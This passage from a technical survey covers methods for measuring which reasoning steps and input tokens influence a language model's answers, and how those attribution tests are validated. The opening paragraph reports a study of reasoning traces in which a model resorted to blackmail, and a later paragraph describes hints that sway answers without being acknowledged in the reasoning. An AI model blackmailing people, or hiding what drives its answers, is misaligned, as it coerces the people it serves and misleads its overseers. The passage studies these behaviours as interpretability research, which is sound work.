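The study also compared ways of replacing a sentence. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and sentences borrowed from other traces, had effects close to zero. Replacements sampled from the model itself at that point in the trace, and selected for the desired meaning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. An inserted sentence may therefore have a small effect only because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

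### Finding the important steps

More recent methods make each approach more exact or reduce the compute it needs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores every step's influence on every later step without generating new text. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one step, runs the model once on the remaining text, and records the average log-probability per token of each later step, so a single pass covers the removed step's effect on all later steps. A linear model turns the results into scores. With one removal per step and no regularization penalty, these equal leave-one-out scores.

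Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the suppression test from *Thought Anchors* on four reasoning models. They removed the highest-scoring steps and measured how far the log-probability of a later step fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better of two versions of the suppression test. The comparison favours AttriCoT, because its scores also measure a fall in log-probability, while the suppression test measures any change in the distribution. Adding removals of random pairs of steps improved AttriCoT by less than 1%.

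Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a reasoning step's importance by regenerating the text from before and after it. Importance is the probability of reaching the original answer after the step minus the probability before it. They estimate each probability from 50 continuations by a small Qwen3 model. If the true probability is one half, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.1, so a single comparison can't reliably detect a change of that size. They therefore look for lasting shifts across the whole trace, and count a step as consequential if it very likely changed the probability by more than 0.1.

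Consequential steps were fairly rare. In one trace, two sentences began with "Alternatively" and suggested a possible mistake. The first had no effect, but the second raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while fewer responses to easier problems did.

A step can score zero on this measure and still be essential. If the model always solves the pen problem, the probability of reaching 34 is 1 from the start and no step can raise it, although the answer depends entirely on the calculations. So a high probability at the first step doesn't show that the model already has the answer. With Qwen3's thinking mode on, the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and Du and colleagues describe more problems as effectively solved before the response begins.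 But the continuations behind these figures include all the remaining reasoning, so they show only that the model would reliably reach the answer by writing out its reasoning.

It's hard to identify the important steps by reading them. When Du and colleagues asked language models to do this, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on correct ones. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-OSS-120B to rank the steps behind each part of a trace. On traces from a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, its best rankings scored 136, compared with 231 for AttriCoT.

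### Does the model use what it writes?

Several studies try to measure how much a reasoning step affects the final answer by stopping the model partway and making it answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the final answer changes when the model must answer right after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then average the two absolute effects. The second test can detect the effect of a step whose information also appears earlier.

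In a 2026 revision of the paper, about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems changed the probability by no more than half a percentage point, as did nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Another large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was deleted. This is better evidence than the individual scores because the steps were deleted together.

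Some of these steps may matter more than their scores suggest. If a model has to answer right after step 1 of the pen problem and can't finish the calculation without writing out the remaining steps, it will probably answer wrongly whether step 1 contains 12 or 13. Step 1 would then look decorative, even though the full solution depends on it. The older test missed sentence 13 because of the same weakness.

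In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find when a model settles on its answer. They stopped three models after every sentence of reasoning and recorded their confidence, using only problems where the reasoning had helped. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the dataset, compared with only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

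The text before the jump clearly affected the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers there and asked for an answer at that point, gpt-oss-20b kept its original answer in 61% of cases. When they left that text intact and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. They conclude that the later reasoning has little or no effect. That seems too strong, because changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The later text may also serve as a check, which would affect the answer only when the earlier reasoning contained a mistake.

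How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained classifiers to read the final answer from the internal states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the classifiers could read the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Responses to difficult science questions showed more signs of genuine reasoning. Sentences in which a model changed course appeared almost only in responses where the classifiers also detected a large shift, so these changes of mind were usually real.

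A hint in the prompt can also influence an answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong option. They selected 40 traces in which the model chose that option without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong option, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning. If an analyst removed the hint but kept such a trace fixed, the answer might hardly change. The hint would then get a low attribution score, even though the model would probably have reasoned differently without it.

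## Testing whether position scores are right

Researchers test position scores by changing the input or the model and checking whether the scores predicted the effect, because there is no list of true influences to compare them with. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions, so scores can be faithful to one kind of change but not to another. The scores must predict the effects of the chosen interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. For masking, valid means that the model saw masked text during training.

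### Removing the highest-scored tokens

The standard test removes tokens in order of their scores and records how far the metric falls. If $m(x)$ is the metric on the full prompt and $x_{\setminus k}$ is the prompt without its $k$ highest-scored tokens, the area over the perturbation curve for $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl( m(x) - m(x_{\setminus k}) \bigr).$$

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) gives an example with four tokens that add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the metric. Suppose a method recovers these contributions exactly.

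| Tokens removed | Fall, highest first | Fall, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The comprehensiveness score is the average when the highest-scored positions are removed first, and a good ranking makes it large. The sufficiency score is the average when the lowest-scored positions are removed first, and a good ranking makes it small because the supposedly important tokens stay until the end. Pramanik and colleagues also report the gap between the two curves, which would be 0.25 in this example.

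The same perfect method would get 0.90 and 0.35 on a model whose tokens contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. It looks better only because that model relies on fewer tokens. In real classifiers on one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest AOPC any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They counted eleven studies that had compared AOPC across models despite such differences. To correct for them, they subtract the lowest possible AOPC for each input from its score and divide by the range between the lowest and highest possible values. A perfect ranking then gets a comprehensiveness of 1 on both example models. Finding these limits for a long input requires an approximate search over removal orders.

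Redundant tokens cause a different problem. In another of their examples, the output is 0.7 if either of two tokens is present, plus 0.3 if either of two others is. Leave-one-out correctly gives all four tokens a score of zero, because removing any one alone changes nothing, so it can't rank them. A random order scores 0.42 on average, while the best order scores 0.60. The test therefore penalises leave-one-out for failing to predict the effect of joint removals, which it isn't meant to predict.

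Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about the same token for the same reason that restoring and corrupting a state can disagree. A redundant clue is sufficient but not necessary, while a clue that works only together with others is necessary but not sufficient.

Some studies count changed predictions instead of measuring the fall. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this and includes a useful control, a random baseline that removes the same number of tokens on average. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a model made a mistake and counted how many top-ranked tokens it had to mask before the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did about equally well. Such counts are easy to understand, but they depend on how far the top token leads the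 runner-up. If the lead is 0.1 logits, masking almost any token might change the prediction.

### When removal breaks the input

Many of these tests remove a token by replacing its vector with zeros. Suppose zeroing the first token of a prompt lowers the answer's log-probability by 6 because that token is an attention sink, while zeroing the word that contains the answer lowers the log-probability by 4. Swapping the first token for another ordinary word lowers it by only 0.1. A method that ranks the first token highest would score best on the zeroing test, even though the choice of word there barely affects the prediction.

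Zeroing can distort attention at ordinary positions too. In a Llama model, a zero embedding produces a zero key in the first layer, so its attention score there is 0. If a head gives 100 other tokens a score of −5 each, one zeroed token takes 60% of the head's attention and adds nothing to its output.

Liu and colleagues' results on Gemma-3 1B show how much the choice of replacement can matter. On story passages, gradient times input scored 1.56 and Integrated Gradients 0.69 when zeros replaced the tokens, but with padding tokens they scored 0.80 and 0.81. A random ranking scored 0.63 in the padding test, so most of the measured fall depended little on finding the right tokens.

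Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports another flaw in a popular "soft" version of the test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and zeroes it otherwise. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and got less than 0.09.

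Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a fixed value $\pi$, then repeating the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. On the same reviews, random scores then came last for sufficiency. But for comprehensiveness on short film-review sentences, random scores beat seven of the eight attribution methods on one model and all eight on the other. For yes–no questions on one model, every method scored above 1.5 for comprehensiveness, where 1 is the effect of zeroing the entire input. Zeroing part of a passage may have pushed the model towards the opposite answer or just confused it, and the score doesn't show which.

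Another version holds the attention weights at their original values, so that zeroing a token removes its content without moving attention elsewhere. This avoids some artefacts but misses any influence the token has through attention. For claims about a token's meaning, I would trust a test with natural replacements over either version.

### Comparing scores with measured effects

*Infidelity* tests the size of the scores as well as their order, whereas AOPC uses only the order. When tokens are removed, infidelity compares the actual fall in the metric with the sum of the removed tokens' scores, then averages the squared error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that different perturbations produce different metrics.

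Which method has the lower error can depend on whether the test removes positions one at a time or together. If either of two clues is enough for the prediction, leave-one-out gives each clue a score of 0, while Shapley values give each ½. When the test removes one clue at a time, the average squared error is 0 for leave-one-out and 0.25 for Shapley values. When it removes both together, the squared error is 1 for leave-one-out and 0 for Shapley values.

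A simpler test is to replace one token at a time and calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. For a single 12-token prompt, this correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.3 by chance alone, so the test needs many prompts. It also favours leave-one-out, because leave-one-out measures nearly the same thing as the test.

Even a perfect score can't reach a correlation of 1 if the measurements are noisy. Suppose each measured effect is the token's typical effect plus a random deviation that depends on the replacement. Let $r$ be the correlation between the effects of two different replacements of the same tokens. The highest correlation a score can expect to reach with the average of $k$ replacements is then

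$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}.$$

If the correlation between two replacements is $r = 0.6$, the ceiling is 0.77 for one replacement, 0.87 for two and 0.97 for ten. The ceiling is higher than $r$ even for one replacement, because $r$ is lowered by noise in both replacements and a perfect score has no noise.

Jin and colleagues used this formula to get the earlier ceiling of 0.86 to 0.91, and they call it a heuristic because their correlations use ranks. For tokens outside the relevant records in their synthetic prompts, the scores from two replacements correlated at only 0.29 to 0.43, which implies a ceiling of about 0.67 to 0.78. RIFT's correlation on those tokens was 0.19 to 0.33, below that ceiling, so noise explains only part of its weakness.

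Some of this apparent noise reflects real differences, because each replacement is a different comparison. An analyst who cares about one particular replacement should report its result separately.

### Prompts with a planted answer

Another approach is to write prompts in which only one place contains the answer. For example, the letter in the record "river: M" is arbitrary, so the model can't know it from training. Jin and colleagues measured the probability that each score ranks a word from the relevant records above an irrelevant word, which would be 0.5 by chance. It was 0.95 to 0.99 for RIFT, 0.58 to 0.73 for attention rollout, and 0.43 to 0.61 for attention flow.

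A planted answer shows where the information was available, but the analyst still has to replace it and see whether the prediction changes to confirm that the model used it. The answer's position should vary across prompts, or a method could pass by always favouring the end of the prompt. A method could also pass many of these tests without looking inside the model, by marking every earlier copy of the answer. Two-hop records make this harder because the method must also find the intermediate word. A method that passes may still be unreliable for weak influences, since planted answers usually have large effects.

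Attribution methods can also be tested on data with no signal to find. In the pseudo-random task mentioned earlier, Kamp and colleagues gave 20-token sequences random labels and trained BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on them, using ten random seeds for each model. The classifiers performed at chance, as expected, but for all six attribution methods, the positions that received the top score varied between training runs by more than random choice would produce. On sequences of commas and full stops, plain gradients in ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position, while Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly. Some of this preference may be real, because a classifier can respond to the first token even when doing so is useless, but the difference between the methods can't come from the model alone.

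A known difference between models can serve the same purpose. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures of faithful reasoning on two models that it had predicted would differ. Every measure found a statistically significant difference, but one based on masking attention found it in the opposite direction to the prediction, so significance alone is not enough to validate a measure.

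### How much the results vary

The choice of attribution method can change a study's conclusion. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, asked Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They scored the question's tokens once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compared the two sets. The table shows the average similarity for Llama-3.1 8B on the ARC-Easy questions.

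| Attribution method | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The explanations look much more consistent with the answers under Integrated Gradients than under LIME when consistency is measured by rank correlation, but the reverse is true for cosine similarity. The two methods were run on slightly different software versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference. Training the models to be more consistent according to one method also did not make them more consistent according to the other.

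Which method scores better also depends on the reference. RIFT clearly beat rollout at predicting the effects of replacement, but when Jin and colleagues used the model's gradient sensitivity as the reference, rollout matched or beat RIFT on some datasets.

Small changes to the model can also change how tokens rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of a model by adding random noise to its weights, then ranked the tokens of test sentences by attention. It reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between variants. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Under fine-tuning, which changed the weights much less, only 14.5% of pairs were this unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The variants are also different models, so their rankings may differ and still be correct.

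Researchers who look for circuits have similar difficulties and have built benchmarks to compare methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) tests how well methods find the parts of a model that perform a task. InterpBench contains small transformers trained to implement circuits chosen in advance, so the right answer is known. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the best average result on MIB came from a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. Zhang and Wang report that their more accurate patching estimates also recovered more of the known heads for the John-and-Mary task. These results support the methods' ability to find components, but they are weaker evidence about position scores, because a method can identify the right head without showing which token it read.

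Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuit may not be unique. They extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, running the search three times for each combination of model and token frequency. Repeated runs at the same frequency gave different edges. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests found different circuits for the two rules.

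The method used to evaluate a circuit can matter more than the method used to find it. Some evaluations keep every edge leaving a head if the circuit includes any one of them. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges.

### Why human agreement is not evidence

An attribution map can highlight words that make sense as reasons for a prediction but that the model didn't rely on. People often judge maps by whether the highlighted words make sense. Huang and Chan give an example in which their method highlights "very little positive" in a negative film review, while other methods highlight only "positive". The longer phrase is a better reason to call the review negative, but the model might have relied on a star rating elsewhere in the text. In that case, the correct map would highlight the rating.

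*Plausibility* usually means agreement with human judgement, and it can change independently of faithfulness. Kamp and colleagues describe earlier work in which more fine-tuning data usually made explanations more plausible but not more faithful. In another study they cite, larger models' explanations were more faithful but no more plausible, although one faithfulness measure gave a different result.

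Agreement with human judgment is also least useful when a model does something people don't expect, such as using a comma to store a summary of earlier text or following a spurious cue. The correct map will look odd in these cases, and rejecting it would hide the behavior that attribution is most needed to find.

### Testing one claim about position 40

Suppose a contract contains "payment is due within 30 days", with "30" at position 40, and the model answers "30" when asked for the payment period. The following steps, which use invented numbers, test whether the token at position 40 affected this answer.

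1. Fix the metric before looking at any results, for example the logit of "30" minus the logit of "60". Suppose it is 6.0 on the original prompt. If it doesn't change later, one can say only that the preference between these two answers didn't change. The model may still have become more likely to give a third answer, which the divergence between the full output distributions would reveal.

2. Choose a contrast that matches the claim. Replacing "30" with "60" tests whether it mattered which number was there. If this has no effect, the model may still have needed some number in that position, which replacing it with "several" would test.

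3. Replace the token in several ways. Say ten other numbers lower the metric by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average were zero, one could say that the answer didn't depend on this token given the rest of the prompt, at least for these replacements. The absolute effects are worth checking too, in case opposite ones cancelled. If position 40 came to attention because it had the highest score among many, these replacements should be new ones.

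4. Compare the effect with position-matched controls, such as irrelevant numbers at nearby positions. If replacing those lowers the metric by 0.3, the effect at position 40 is hard to distinguish from the effect of changing any number there. This doesn't prove that it is zero.

5. Patch the internal state at position 40 after each layer, using the "60" prompt as the source. If only the early layers have an effect, the information had probably moved elsewhere by the later ones. If no layer has an effect, the answer didn't require this state while the others stayed intact. The reverse test is to change every mention of the payment period to "60" and restore the original state at position 40 alone. A null result there means that the state was not sufficient, though it may still have contributed.

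6. Block attention from the final position to position 40, then from all later positions. If the first block has no effect, the model didn't need to read the token directly at the end, but it could have read it through another position. If blocking every later position in every layer has no effect, the answer didn't need anything from position 40 given the rest of the text. Blocking also redistributes attention, so an effect should be checked against blocks at control positions.

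7. Search the prompt for redundant information and replace it at the same time. Suppose the contract repeats "30 days" at position 310. Replacing that mention alone lowers the metric by 0.5, but replacing both lowers it by 8.0. The two positions back each other up, and the small effect in step 3 was misleading. If joint replacement had also changed nothing, one could rule out redundancy between these two mentions, but not with a third that nobody had found.

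8. Report the size of the effect and its uncertainty. Here the ten replacements at position 40 give a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.76. If ten joint replacements have a standard deviation of 1.0, their interval is about 7.3 to 8.7. To claim that an effect is negligible, the analyst should decide beforehand what size would matter and show that the whole interval lies below it. An interval that merely includes zero leaves the question open. These intervals also describe one prompt, so a claim about how the model reads contracts in general would need many contracts, with the uncertainty calculated across them.
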